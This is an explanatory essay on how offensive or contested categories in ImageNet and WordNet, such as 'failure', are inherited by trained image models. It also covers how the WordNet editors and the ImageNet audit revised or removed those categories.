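# How value judgments in dataset labels carry over into trained models

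## Labels, taxonomies and what a model learns from them

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs in 21,841 categories. Computer scientists have used it since it was presented in 2009 to train and test programs that recognize what a picture shows. *Excavating AI* (Crawford and Paglen, 2019) reports that a photograph of a child wearing sunglasses was in the category "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person".

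The category comes from WordNet, a database of English words that Princeton University developed in the 1980s. WordNet groups words with roughly the same meaning into sets called synsets, each with a short definition. Open English Wordnet (2024), a later edition, defines this one as "a person with a record of failing; someone who loses consistently". The entry also links to the synset *depreciation • derogation • disparagement*, which covers communication that belittles somebody, so the editors evidently know how people use these words. The entry is fine in a dictionary, because English speakers do call each other losers and someone may need to look the word up. But ImageNet's builders used it as a folder for photographs, which turned the definition into a claim about a particular child. No photograph can show a record of failing, least of all a photograph of a child.

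Every labeled dataset rests on decisions like these, and a model trained on the labels also learns from those decisions. Dataset builders have since deleted many of the offensive categories. It is less clear whether the deletions also affect the models, and the answer depends a good deal on what "removing a category" means.

### From a label to a representation

A label scheme is the set of categories a dataset allows, with their names, definitions and relations to one another. ImageNet's categories form a hierarchy, or taxonomy, in which everything that belongs to a category also belongs to the broader category above it. The page *unfortunate person* in HyperDic, an online dictionary that follows WordNet, lists "failure" as a kind of unfortunate person. AudioEnglish's entry *Unfortunate person* puts that category directly under "person". Everything beneath "person" makes up the person subtree.

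A classifier is a program that takes an input and picks a category for it from a fixed list. Most image classifiers work in two stages. A neural network first turns the picture $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, often several hundred or a few thousand of them. This list is the picture's representation. The final stage holds a list of weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each category $k$, and computes a score

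$$s_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k.$$

A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities, $p_k = e^{s_k} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$, and the most probable category is the answer.

Training means adjusting all these numbers, over many labeled examples, so as to make $-\log p_y$ small, where $y$ is the category that the dataset gives for the picture. The adjustment affects the final weights, and it affects the network as well. With the weights held still, the quickest way to reduce the error is to move $h(x)$ in the direction

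$$w_y - \sum_k p_k w_k,$$

that is, toward the weights of the picture's assigned category and away from the average of all the categories' weights, each counted by its current probability. Over millions of such steps, pictures with the same label tend to gather and pictures with different labels tend to separate. The pattern of which inputs end up close together, far apart or along a common direction is the model's concept structure.

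The label $y$ is only an index number, so the network never receives the word "failure" or its definition. If several hundred photographs carry the same number, training pushes the network to use any visible feature that they share and other photographs lack, perhaps sunglasses, a facial expression or worn clothes. Crawford and Paglen doubt that any visual essence unites such a category, and they are surely right. But a large network can learn from a loose correlation or, failing that, memorize some of the pictures.

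Most developers start from a pretrained model, which has already had long training on a large general dataset, rather than train a network from scratch. Suppose a developer wants to tell flower species apart. She replaces the network's final stage with one for flower categories and trains it on her own, much smaller dataset. If she also lets the network's existing weights change, she is fine-tuning it; otherwise the network stays frozen. Either way, her product no longer includes the original categories, but it still uses the representation they helped shape.

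Researchers often use a linear probe to find out what a representation contains. They freeze the model, compute $h(x)$ for pictures with and without some property, and fit a single list of weights $v$ and a constant $c$ so that $v \cdot h(x) + c$ is positive for pictures with the property and negative for the rest. If the probe then sorts new pictures well above chance, the representation contains the distinction in a form that is easy to extract. But the model may not use the distinction. Pictures that look different will also usually get different representations, whatever labels were used in training. For example, a probe for sunglasses would probably succeed on a network trained without the label "sunglasses". A successful probe is therefore little evidence of a category's effect unless there is a comparison model trained without that category. A failed probe doesn't prove that the distinction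 is absent, since a more complicated classifier might still find it.

### Four kinds of judgment

In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied how people classify diseases, nursing work and, under apartheid, people by race. They describe a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to do some kind of work. Ideally, the boxes follow one consistent principle, never overlap and leave nothing out. Bowker and Star found no working system that meets these conditions and doubted that any could. Where the boxes fall short, someone has to make a choice, and in a dataset there are four kinds of choices.

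One value judgment in a dataset is the choice of which categories to include. UTKFace, a dataset of over 20,000 faces that Crawford and Paglen examined, records gender as 0 or 1 and race as a number from 0 to 4, for White, Black, Asian, Indian and "Others". A classifier trained on these labels cannot return a third gender, however many pictures it is trained on. Prabhu and Birhane (2020) make the general point in *Large Datasets* that declaring a taxonomy brings some things into existence and makes others invisible. The reasons for choosing categories can be merely practical. Bowker and Star report that the original International Classification of Diseases had some 200 diseases because that was the most that would fit on the census sheets of the time.

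Someone also has to decide how finely to divide each part of a label scheme. ImageNet's annual competition used a subset of 1,000 categories, now known as ImageNet-1k. For the 2012 edition, the organizers replaced 90 of them with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, note that dog breeds make up more than a tenth of the dataset and ask whether this reflects human experience or that of dog owners. These choices affect the model directly, because training teaches it to separate images only where the scheme gives them different labels.

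Sometimes the line between two categories corresponds to no real difference. ImageNet-1k has one category for "laptop" and another for "notebook computer". When Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to words, on the training pictures labeled "laptop", it classified 44.6% of them as notebooks and 35.8% as laptops. The full ImageNet makes equally fine distinctions between people, with separate categories for assistant and associate professors.

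People can care how narrow or broad categories are for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Bowker and Star describe a health insurer's coding system in which doctors wanted many narrow categories so that they could bill each procedure separately, while hospital administrators and data-entry staff wanted fewer, broader ones.

The names and definitions of categories, and their places in the hierarchy, also carry judgments. HyperDic's list of unfortunate persons includes "amputee" alongside "failure" and "homeless person". Many amputees would dispute that they are unfortunate, but the hierarchy puts every amputee in that category. Official statistics have carried similar judgments. Bowker and Star mention that by 1930 international rules for recording causes of death treated an adult's starvation as misfortune and a child's as homicide.

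The images in a category may also not match its definition. WordNet defines "sunglass", in the singular, as a convex lens for starting fires. Kisel and colleagues found that ImageNet's category of that name contains ordinary sunglasses, as does the separate category "sunglasses". A model trained on both categories still has to separate them, without any images of the fire-starting lens to distinguish them. A model therefore may not have learned what a category's name means.

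Lastly, somebody decides whether a given example belongs in a category. ImageNet's builders collected pictures from the web under provisional labels taken from the text at the source, then asked paid crowd workers to confirm whether each picture showed the thing in question. According to Kisel and colleagues, the workers saw the definition and a Wikipedia link but no alternative labels. A worker on the "failure" category could therefore accept or reject the child in sunglasses, but could not answer that the picture simply showed a child. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) concludes that in ImageNet-1k the search query typically determined the label more than anything in the picture did.

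Text datasets have the same problem. The survey *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes a dataset for training toxicity detectors in which words for queer identities were disproportionately associated with the label "toxic". A model trained on such data can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity, even if no one decided that they were.

Better annotation helps with only part of this. Volkov and colleagues checked the 50,000 images used to test models on ImageNet-1k and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Accuracy on those images is still the most commonly reported figure in visual recognition, and most researchers still use the 2012 labels. The seven annotators had training, shared definitions and regular discussions, but they all had a European background and learned about unfamiliar items, such as the abaya, from online material. Volkov and colleagues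 say that their corrections do not change ImageNet's problematic categories. An error rate assumes there is a correct answer, and it is hard to say what a correct set of photographs for the label "failure" would be.

Bowker and Star write that "each standard and each category valorizes some point of view and silences another." They consider this inescapable, and dangerous rather than bad. They argue that the danger grows as the choices behind a system become less visible. Once the system is running, its users forget the negotiations that shaped it, which survive in archives, if anyone kept records, or in the design of software and forms.

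Bowker and Star imagine two clerks entering records in one medical database. One regards abortion as a crime and leaves it out, while the other regards it as a routine procedure and records it. A third person later compiles figures from the database for a court case about legalizing abortion and sees no sign of the disagreement. A developer who downloads a pretrained model is in much the same position, with even less to inspect, since the file contains millions of numbers and no definitions. Bowker and Star's cases come from offices and hospitals, so they cannot settle what a neural network retains, which has to be measured.

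### What "removing a category" can mean

If ImageNet's curators replaced the name "failure" with a neutral term or a bare code, they would spare people the insult, which has some value. Renaming the label would make no difference to an ordinary classifier, because training uses the label's index number, so the same run on the renamed dataset would yield the same model. But it can affect models that learn from captions, because they train on the words themselves.

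They might instead remove the output by deleting $w_k$ and $b_k$ for that one category. The classifier can then no longer output "failure", and the child in sunglasses gets whichever remaining category scores highest, which could well be "unfortunate person". The representation $h(x)$ does not change. If the network does place the old category's pictures together, anyone with the network and some example pictures can recover the category by fitting new weights, as a linear probe does.

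Removing the images goes further, but it doesn't change models already trained on them or copies of the dataset that others have already downloaded, as Crawford and Paglen pointed out when ImageNet's pictures of people began to go offline in 2019. It also takes a usable picture of a child out of the dataset. With relabeling, the curators keep the picture and change, merge or delete its category. Moving the picture to "child" removes the judgment, but merging "failure" into the category above it still labels the child an "unfortunate person".

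The model still tends to group these pictures together and apart from others. Removing that tendency requires changing the model's internal representation or training a new model that never learns the distinction. For "failure", it is unclear what to remove, because the network had no concept of failing and had learned only some visible traits that went with the label. If one of those traits was sunglasses, erasing it would damage the model's ability to recognize sunglasses. If it was a sign of poverty, the problem is the connection between poverty and the category, and a model might need to recognize the sign without making that connection. Deleting the pictures and retraining may not help, because pictures under other labels may teach the same grouping.

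When a dataset's curators announce that they have "removed" an offensive or contested category, they may have taken away its name, its images or the model's output for it, or relabeled its examples. They can make any of these changes without the others. The question is whether the distinction then persists inside models, and more strongly than in a model that never had the category. The comparison matters because models would learn some groupings from the photographs alone. If the distinction largely disappears when developers retrain on corrected labels, then cleaning the dataset solves most of the problem, at least for future models. If it persists, curators will have to examine the rest of the training data or the model.

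## How WordNet describes people and how its editors have revised it

WordNet began in 1985, when a group of psychologists and linguists at Princeton University set out to let people search a dictionary by meaning instead of alphabetically, as Miller, Beckwith and colleagues recount in *Introduction to WordNet* (1993). The group also wanted to test theories about how people store words in memory, using the whole common vocabulary instead of the fifty or a hundred words psychologists had usually tried. Neither purpose involved pictures. By 1993 the database held about 95,600 word forms and 70,100 meanings.

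### Synsets, definitions and "is a kind of" links

Two words belong in the same synset if, in some context, swapping one for the other leaves the truth of a sentence unchanged. The word "board" appears in one synset with "plank" and in another with "committee", and anyone who knows English can tell from the other word which meaning is intended. Miller and colleagues write that synsets "merely signify that the concepts exist"; they don't explain the meanings. A person or machine would need far more information to build up a concept from nothing, and the group did not try to provide it.

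The group expected people to use WordNet alongside an ordinary dictionary, and began adding short definitions only later, when synonyms alone could not separate the senses of words such as "case", which has eight senses among man-made objects. Miller jokes that the editors of ordinary dictionaries leave things out because they aren't writing for "an idiot, a Martian, or a computer". WordNet's links supply some of what is missing, but its definitions are also written for readers who already know the concept and only need a reminder.

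The links between nouns mostly mean "is a kind of". The editors judge a link by whether native speakers accept a sentence such as "an oak is a kind of tree". The narrower category inherits every feature of the broader one and adds at least one feature of its own, so a feature recorded in the wrong place spreads to the categories below it. If the editors recorded wheels as a part of vehicles, sleds would inherit wheels, so they created a separate synset for wheeled vehicles. "Person" is one of the 25 general concepts from which the noun hierarchies start. The chains below it are usually only three or four links long. One of the longest runs from "televangelist" through "evangelist", "preacher", "clergyman" and "spiritual leader" to "person".

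Psychologists already disagreed about this design when the group adopted it. In a 1969 experiment, people took less time to confirm that a canary can sing than that it has skin, as if they had to fetch the second fact from the more general category "animal". But people are also faster to confirm that a robin is a bird than that an ostrich is, although the theory places both one step below "bird", and many psychologists abandoned it. WordNet's builders kept the theory and suggested that the reaction times reflected how people use words more than what the words mean. The hierarchy is thus a contested hypothesis about how people remember words, and nobody proposed it as a theory of what kinds of people there are.

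### Where judgments enter the entries on people

WordNet 3.0 (2006) has a synset "unwelcome person". Choo and Bond (2021) point out in *Taboo Wordnet* that nearly everything beneath it is an insult, such as "ingrate", "cad" or "sneak". English speakers would probably accept that a cad is a kind of unwelcome person, so the link passes the editors' test. But the test only measures what people are willing to say. Whether someone is unwelcome depends on who is judging, and the hierarchy has no place for that information, so it records that a cad is an unwelcome person in the same way as it records that an oak is a plant.

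Ethnic slurs fit the hierarchy even less well. WordNet has a synset of four slurs for Germans, with the definition "offensive term for a person of German descent", and places it under "German", which means a person of German nationality. The link is wrong because a person of German descent, such as an American with German grandparents, may well not be a German national. The slurs' definition also describes a term, while the definition of "German" describes a person, so one can't be a kind of the other. Most importantly, a narrower category is supposed to add a feature that distinguishes some members of the broader category from others, but the slurs add only the speaker's contempt.

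The editors had limited options. The slur and the neutral word nearly pass the substitution test for synonyms, but putting them in one synset would present them as interchangeable. Choo and Bond propose replacing such links, where appropriate, with "inter-register synonymy", a relation for words that refer to the same thing with different connotations. This seems to me to describe the language correctly, and it would remove the slurs from the list of kinds of German.

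Princeton WordNet often described women's roles in terms of men's. *Remedying Gender Bias in Open English Wordnet* (McCrae, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "horseman", defined as "a man skilled in equitation", and "horsewoman", defined as "a woman horseman". "Viscount" had two senses, a British peer and a son or younger brother of a count, while "viscountess" had only one, the wife or widow of a viscount. "Policewoman" came under a synset that contained both "police officer" and "policeman", so WordNet classified a policewoman as a kind of policeman.

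WordNet's editors can warn readers about a word by adding a usage tag. The tag links the word's entry to a synset that names a kind of usage, and the link from "failure" to "disparagement" in the later edition appears to be one. Of the 29 usage categories in WordNet 3.0, Choo and Bond count three that concern offensive language: disparagement (40 entries), ethnic slur (12), and obscenity (9). The editors applied these tags inconsistently. One slur for Japanese people is tagged as disparagement but not as an ethnic slur. A coarse word for the penis has the obscenity tag, but one for the female genitals doesn't, even though it is defined as obscene.

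Other dictionaries are no more uniform in how they label vulgar or insulting words. One edition of the American Heritage Dictionary had separate labels for vulgar, obscene and offensive words, and kept "offensive" for terms such as racial slurs. Merriam-Webster's Collegiate instead graded words by whether people sometimes, often or usually consider them vulgar. Ordinary insults such as "idiot" and "slacker" normally get no label, so readers have to work out from the definitions that they are unkind.

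The linguist Geoffrey Pullum has suggested keeping offensiveness out of definitions. As Choo and Bond describe his view, an obscene word for the penis should be defined simply as "a penis" and tagged separately as "vulgar". This keeps facts about the word apart from facts about the thing, but anyone who reuses the definitions without the tags loses the warning.

### Taboo Wordnet: marking the words

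Choo and Bond wanted to help software detect abuse online and started with Japanese. Researchers had compiled 1,688 offensive or inappropriate Japanese words but did not publish the list, mainly because they didn't want their organization associated with a dictionary of abuse. They offered it to the Japanese wordnet project instead. Choo and Bond matched 397 of the words to existing synsets by looking them up in the Japanese wordnet, and another 421 by hand. They decided that 226 needed new synsets and that 71 were phrases whose meaning followed from their parts. The remaining 573 still needed review by native speakers.

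Wordnets in different languages share synsets, so a tag assigned because of a Japanese word can also apply to English words. Choo and Bond gave the disparagement tag to everything that the Japanese list classed as an insult, and to every category below "criminal", "unpleasant person" or "bad person". They then checked the English entries against a website's list of swear words and found another 38 vulgar synsets. They added three topic tags, for sex, excrement and LGBTQ+ terms. In total they marked 912 synsets, many with more than one tag.

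| Tag | Number in WordNet 3.0 | Number in Taboo Wordnet |
|---|---|---|
| Disparagement | 40 | 630 |
| Ethnic slur | 12 | 14 |
| Obscenity | 9 | 48 |
| Sexual (topic) | none | 274 |
| Excrement (topic) | none | 33 |
| LGBTQ+ (topic) | none | 9 |

Tagging whole branches makes the tags more consistent, but it assumes that a term's place in the hierarchy shows whether it is offensive. The rule covers every term for a kind of criminal, including terms a court could accurately apply to someone it has convicted. It misses insults that the editors placed elsewhere. "Failure", for example, comes under "unfortunate person", so it would get a tag only if the Japanese list supplied one.

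Choo and Bond tested the result against a list of about 1,280 offensive words from Wordnik, an online English dictionary. WordNet's original tags matched 18 of them, the enlarged usage tags 82, and all the tags together 163. The longest list in HurtLex, a multilingual lexicon of hurtful words, has almost 6,000 words and matched 139. Some of the mismatch arises because Wordnik often lists plurals separately and WordNet lacks many colloquial expressions. Still, there is no agreed list of offensive words to check a new one against. The Japanese version of HurtLex and the Japanese researchers' list have only 154 words in common. HurtLex relies heavily on translation, and its Japanese version includes the ordinary word for "small bird".

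Marking offensive words suits the purpose better than deleting them, because software cannot look up a slur that editors have removed. A tag can also apply to only one meaning of a word. *Shakuhachi*, for instance, means a bamboo flute but is also slang for a sexual act, and a system that distinguishes between meanings can treat only the slang as offensive. Choo and Bond had not yet decided how to mark slurs that the people they target have partly reclaimed, or expressions that have only recently become offensive. Both would need more detail than a single tag provides.

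The LGBTQ+ tag is harder to defend. The other two topics Choo and Bond added are sex and excrement, whereas "gay" and "lesbian" describe people, and the scheme has no corresponding tag for heterosexual people. In the tag's favor, Choo and Bond say that their topic tags cover words that are potentially inappropriate but not necessarily offensive, and WordNet already had neutral topics such as law and music. A researcher studying abuse of gay people might also find the tag useful. The tag came from a subcategory that the Japanese list called "controversial", and it carried over to English because the two languages share synsets.

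Users can easily miss the distinction between inappropriate and offensive, because the project's download page, bond-lab's *taboown*, introduces all six categories as synsets "considered potentially offensive". A developer who used the whole list as a filter could block a woman who calls herself a lesbian. The toxicity dataset that linked words for queer identities to the label "toxic" had a similar fault.

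### The gender revision in Open English Wordnet

Princeton updated WordNet only once after 2006, and required an expert to review and make every change. In 2019 a group that included Christiane Fellbaum, one of WordNet's original authors, began publishing a separate version that anyone can propose changes to. McCrae, Rademaker and colleagues (2019), in *English WordNet 2019*, say that they generally prefer not to remove synsets. One they might delete is "de-ionate", a verb that hardly anyone seems to use. By that standard, a slur in common use would stay. They were more cautious about additions, and thought some slang from another project might be too vulgar or short-lived to include. The 2022 edition added links and terms from Taboo Wordnet, according to Open English Wordnet's *Downloads*.

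The 2024 edition revised the treatment of gender. McCrae, Zhu and colleagues added 317 synsets and changed the definitions or links of more than 400 others. They searched for gendered words using a list in Wiktionary and endings such as "-man" and "-woman". The endings matched 1,092 words, of which 556 were gendered. The rest included "German" and "brahman".

For example, the editors took "policeman" out of the synset it shared with "police officer" and gave it its own synset, linked to "man". They linked "policewoman" to "woman". "Police officer" is now the neutral term, and "policewoman" no longer comes under a synset that contains "policeman". The old arrangement could force software that assigns each word in a text to a synset to put a reference to a female officer in a category that also meant "policeman". The change also helps with translation, since German has separate words for male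 and female officers.

Other cases needed different repairs. "Actress" was already under the neutral "actor" and needed only a link to "woman". "Alumnus", "alumna" and "graduate" shared one synset, but the first two are not interchangeable, so the editors separated them. They added "trophy husband" as a counterpart to "trophy wife" after finding evidence that people use it. They declined to invent a male counterpart to "slovenly woman" because doing so would have extended a prejudice about women to men.

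It is less clear what happened to "slovenly woman" itself. McCrae and colleagues write that they removed most terms of this kind, mainly because the meaning follows from the separate words, but also that the 2024 changes removed no synsets. Both statements can be true if the editors deleted the phrase from a synset and kept the other words in it, in which case the category still exists under those words.

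In the 2023 edition, McCrae and colleagues found 181 places where a definition used a male pronoun for someone who could be of any gender, such as a researcher who "devotes himself" to research. They found only two such uses of a female pronoun, for a shopper and a teacher. They replaced most of these pronouns with singular "they", rejecting "he or she" partly because it puts the man first and leaves out people who use neither pronoun.

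Some imbalances remained. Definitions of women's roles grew from an average of 8.1 words in Princeton's version to 8.7, while definitions of men's roles averaged 9.5. Among famous people, the 2024 edition has 6,778 names for men and 845 for women, counting alternative names for the same person. McCrae and colleagues think this gap is hard to correct while still reflecting a history in which women were kept out of the roles that bring fame. The project had also stopped adding or removing proper nouns. McCrae and colleagues acknowledge that the revision treats gender as binary.

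The 2025 edition, released on December 31, 2025, moves proper nouns into a separate resource called Open English Namenet, so the main edition no longer has the imbalance in names. A second version, 2025+, adds a selection of names back and covers about as much as earlier editions did, so it probably has much of the same imbalance. The release notes list no further changes to gendered or offensive terms.

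### A dictionary entry as an image category

Lexicographers keep slurs in dictionaries because people use them. Dictionary.com's help page *Why Are There Offensive Or Explicit Words In The Dictionary?* says a dictionary's purpose is to define words "as they are actually used", with labels and notes to explain the context. Oxford Languages' *Sensitive Content* describes regular reviews of the labels on offensive words. Keeping slurs makes sense in a reference work because someone who meets an unfamiliar slur needs to find out that it is one, and would be more likely to repeat it if the entry were deleted.

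The argument weakens when people use the same words for another purpose. Writers use a thesaurus to find words for their own text. In Apache OpenOffice's *Issue 28240*, a maintainer proposed removing two slurs from the program's thesaurus because people now used them only as insults. A user objected that removing every word that might offend someone would leave a tiny dictionary. Scrabble players use words to score points and don't need to know what they mean. When NASPA, an association of Scrabble players, polled people about deleting slurs from its word list, it counted a word as offensive if any of its source dictionaries listed it as only offensive. NASPA was using labels written to explain words to help decide which words to delete.

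A dataset builder who files a man's photograph under a slur against Germans puts the word to yet another use by applying the insult to him, as with the child in the category "failure". A usage tag helps only if the builder reads it and leaves the category out, because neither the tag nor the category's name reaches the model.

The slur also makes no sense as a visual category, because it refers to the same people as the neutral word and differs in the speaker's attitude. Any difference a model finds between the two sets of pictures must come from how the builders collected and sorted them. If they searched the web for the slur, for instance, they would tend to get pictures that hostile people had posted with it.

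A revision that improves WordNet as a dictionary can make it worse as a set of image categories. Separating "policeman" from "policewoman" lets a text refer to either without treating one as the standard case. In an image dataset, annotators would have to decide an officer's gender from a photograph, and a model trained on their labels would learn to do the same. The hierarchy explicitly marks 1,186 role words as male or female in the 2024 edition, up from 248 in Princeton's WordNet 3.1. ImageNet's builders took their categories from Princeton's version more than a decade earlier, so the categories had neither the added divisions nor the tags from Taboo Wordnet.

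## How ImageNet inherited WordNet's categories of people and removed most of them

ImageNet began with an abandoned WordNet side project. Christiane Fellbaum told Fei-Fei Li, then a junior professor at Princeton, about a plan to illustrate each WordNet concept with one picture. Li decided to collect large numbers of pictures for each concept instead. Senior colleagues advised her against it and reviewers rejected her federal grant applications, as Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2021) recount in *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets*. The dataset had 3.2 million pictures when Li's team presented it in 2009 and reached its full size in 2011.

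The full ImageNet dataset had 21,841 categories, of which 2,832 were kinds of people, with about 1.18 million pictures between them. The smaller ImageNet-1k has only three such categories: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The dispute over ImageNet's labels for people is therefore almost entirely about the full dataset.

### How a word became a category of photographs

*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) reports that Li's team started with WordNet's nouns and, in 2009, removed every synset whose definition contained a warning such as "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur". This rule would have removed the slurs for Germans, but "failure" stayed in because its definition contains no warning. Several sexual slurs and profanities also stayed in.

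The team collected candidate pictures for each synset from several search engines, adding related words to the queries and translating them into other languages to get more variety. Search engines at the time could not analyze what a picture showed, so they relied mostly on captions and tags, and only about one result in ten was right.

A search engine also returns pictures for words that don't describe appearance, and it tends to return the most distinctive ones. The pictures for "Bahamian" mostly showed people in traditional costumes that Bahamians wear only on special occasions. The pictures for "mother" mainly showed women holding children, although a woman is a mother whether or not her children are with her. Yang and colleagues also cite research showing that image searches for occupations exaggerate the real gender imbalance in those occupations.

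Finally, people had to check the pictures. Li's collaborator Jia Deng calculated that this would take Princeton undergraduates 19 years. The team turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries went through more than 160 million candidate pictures. They sorted an average of 50 pictures a minute and kept about 9%.

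People who are asked whether a picture shows a certain thing tend to say yes, especially if the picture fits a stereotype. The team's software therefore required more workers to agree on a picture when the category was harder to judge. This reduced errors, but a category with many candidate pictures could still end up with some. Suppose each worker wrongly accepts a picture one time in five, and five workers must all accept it. A wrong picture then gets through about three times in ten thousand, so a category with 20,000 wrong candidates would still end up with about six. The real number would be higher if the workers shared stereotypes, because they would then make the same mistakes.

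Some workers also seem to have judged pictures by the category's name without reading the definition. The WordNet synset "ancient" means a person who lived in ancient times, but ImageNet's pictures for it included many of ancient artifacts, some with no person in them.

Denton and colleagues object to the assumptions behind this procedure. The ImageNet team described the workers' task as "verification" and the search results as 10% accurate, and both descriptions imply that a picture's category is a matter of fact. The procedure also treated workers as interchangeable and settled their disagreements by majority vote. In one talk, Li described an undergraduate who could say what a picture showed after seeing it for a fraction of a second, and stressed that the student was "not special".

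These assumptions do little harm for a category such as "Burmese cat", because a careful person with a reference book can usually identify the breed. But if five strangers agree that a woman looks like a snob, this shows only that they share an idea of what snobs look like. The workers' agreement made such labels look more reliable than they were.

### The essay, the app and the audit

The media scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen had studied image datasets for two years when they published *Excavating AI* in September 2019. Besides the child in sunglasses, they found photos of a pregnant woman asleep on a plane under "snob", a man eating a sandwich under "selfish person" and a young woman on a beach towel under "kleptomaniac". They also criticized the hierarchy, which put an outdated word for intersex people under "bisexual", and "bisexual" under "sensualist". The Library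 of Congress once similarly classified books on gay life under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes". It changed the heading in 1972 after a campaign by librarians.

Paglen's studio also built ImageNet Roulette, a web app that let people try the labels on themselves. The studio trained a standard image classifier on only the person categories, leaving out proper nouns. When someone uploaded a photograph, a face detector found any faces and the classifier labeled each one. The app spread quickly on social media that September. *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images* (Ruiz, 2019) reports that an editor at The Verge, a technology news site, was labeled a "pipe smoker" and a "flight attendant", while people of color reported getting racist slurs. One man wrote that whatever picture he uploaded, the app returned only words for Black people.

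These reports don't show how often the app insulted people, since users were more likely to share a shocking result than a dull one. The app also had to choose one of its labels for every face, even when none fit well. Still, it showed that an ordinary network trained on these categories will apply slurs to strangers. The app was much weaker evidence about products in use, because researchers normally used ImageNet to recognize objects and, as Crawford and Paglen themselves point out, rarely discussed the person categories.

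On September 17, 2019, Yang and colleagues announced on ImageNet's website that they would remove more than half of the pictures of people. Crawford and Paglen's exhibition *Training Humans* had opened in Milan five days earlier. The headline of Ruiz's article credited the art project with the removal. Denton and colleagues also write that the removal came five days after the release of ImageNet Roulette.

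Yang and colleagues, who included Li and Deng, started the audit with funding from the US National Science Foundation on September 1, 2018, before the essay, the app and the exhibition appeared. They disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019 and submitted their paper in August. Their announcement stresses that they conceived and carried out the work on their own. The essay supports these dates, because Crawford and Paglen describe 1.2 million pictures of people disappearing from the website that January. The two groups seem to have been in touch, since Crawford and Paglen thank Olga Russakovsky, one of the audit's five authors. The publicity came a year too late to have prompted the audit, but it may have affected the timing of the announcement.

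It is harder to explain why nobody acted for almost ten years. ImageNet's creators told Wired (2019) that their early quality control had not worked. Alexander Wong, a professor at Waterloo who had studied biases in ImageNet, suggested that researchers in 2009 were preoccupied with getting object recognition to work at all.

Crawford and Paglen welcomed the removal as a first step and took the app offline, but they doubted that deleting terms would solve the problem. They argue in their essay that any labeled collection of pictures of people involves a decision about what the pictures mean and who gets to say so. They also saw a drawback to deletion, since researchers can't trace a fault in a trained system to its source if the data has disappeared. In a note to the journal version of the essay, they disclose that they had kept a backup of ImageNet.

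### Lyons's objections to the exhibition

Michael Lyons, a researcher at Ritsumeikan University in Japan, accused Crawford and Paglen of doing what they criticized. He helped create JAFFE, a set of photographs of ten Japanese women posing facial expressions, which their essay uses as its introductory example of a training set. The women had agreed to non-commercial scientific use. In *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, Lyons (2020) objects that Crawford and Paglen showed the pictures at a ticketed exhibition in Milan and a fashion event in Paris without asking the women or the researchers. Photographs of the displays by visitors and the press spread online, and Getty Images offered one that clearly showed a woman's face for sale until Lyons had it taken down.

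The Fondazione Prada, which hosted the Milan exhibition, replied that this was non-commercial scientific research. Crawford had said in an interview that people who recognized themselves could ask to have their picture removed. Lyons answers that consent has to come first. He is right that an offer of removal doesn't replace consent, especially when the women had no reason to know about the exhibition. The journal that published the essay in 2021 later removed one figure and replaced part of another because of concerns about copyright and consent.

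Lyons also disputes Crawford and Paglen's claim that JAFFE's purpose was to help machines recognize emotions. He and his colleagues took the photographs in 1996 to test a model of how people perceive facial expressions, and they described the expressions as posed. Computer scientists began training classifiers on the photographs only later. Lyons (2021) repeats these objections in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* and answers the essay's statements about JAFFE one by one.

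He has an obvious interest, but he supports his account with the documents that came with the dataset. His objections do not affect the findings about ImageNet, and he credits the project with making its "bizarre and demeaning labels" widely known. Like WordNet, JAFFE began as a tool for psychological research.

Lyons distinguishes datasets of photographs that researchers take themselves, with known terms of consent, from datasets they collect in bulk from the web. ImageNet was collected from the web. Its builders never asked the people in the pictures for consent, and relabeling or deleting categories doesn't change that for the people who remain in the dataset.

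### Removing the unsafe categories

Yang and colleagues first had 12 graduate students in their department, from four countries, review the names and definitions of all 2,832 person synsets. The students marked each synset 0 for offensive, 1 for sensitive or 2 for safe. Offensive terms were those that would offend in any context, such as slurs and profanity, and sensitive terms were those that could offend if applied inappropriately. The instructions gave nationality, race, religion, politics, sex and sexual orientation as examples of sensitive terms, along with anything negative the student would not like to be called.

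Yang and colleagues wanted no sensitive or offensive terms on the safe list, even if many harmless ones were lost. They told students to choose sensitive or offensive when unsure. Every entry in the students' spreadsheets also started at 0, so a synset counted as offensive until a student changed it.

The students marked 1,593 synsets as unsafe, 438 of them offensive and 1,155 sensitive. Almost three quarters of the unsafe categories were words that people use every day without giving offense, such as "orphan", "Zen Buddhist", "Anglo-Saxon" and "crossover voter". WordNet still has all these words, but it makes sense to remove them from an image dataset because calling a stranger an orphan from a photograph is presumptuous, even though the word is polite.

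The line between sensitive and offensive categories is less clear. The students' instructions listed "thief" as sensitive, while the announcement by Yang and colleagues gave "racist" as an example of an offensive one, though both words describe bad conduct. The inconsistency had no practical effect because the team removed both groups.

### Removing categories that are hard to picture

That left 1,239 categories. Many of them, such as "philanthropist" and "vegetarian", can't be identified from a photograph. To find such categories, Yang and colleagues borrowed a measure from psychology called imageability, which is how easily a word calls up a mental image. Workers on Mechanical Turk rated each synset from 1, very hard to picture, to 5, very easy. The instructions gave "swimmer" as an example of a 5, "liar" as a 1, and "professor" as in between.

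To detect careless workers, the team mixed in 20 synsets with a fixed correct answer of either 1 or 5. If $Q$ is the set of these questions that a worker answered, $\hat{x}_i$ the worker's rating and $x_i$ the correct one, the worker's error is

$$\text{Error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q}(\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2}.$$

The team discarded all ratings from anyone with an error of 2 or more. A worker who answered 3 every time would be off by exactly 2 on each question, so the rule excluded anyone who did no better than a worker giving that constant answer.

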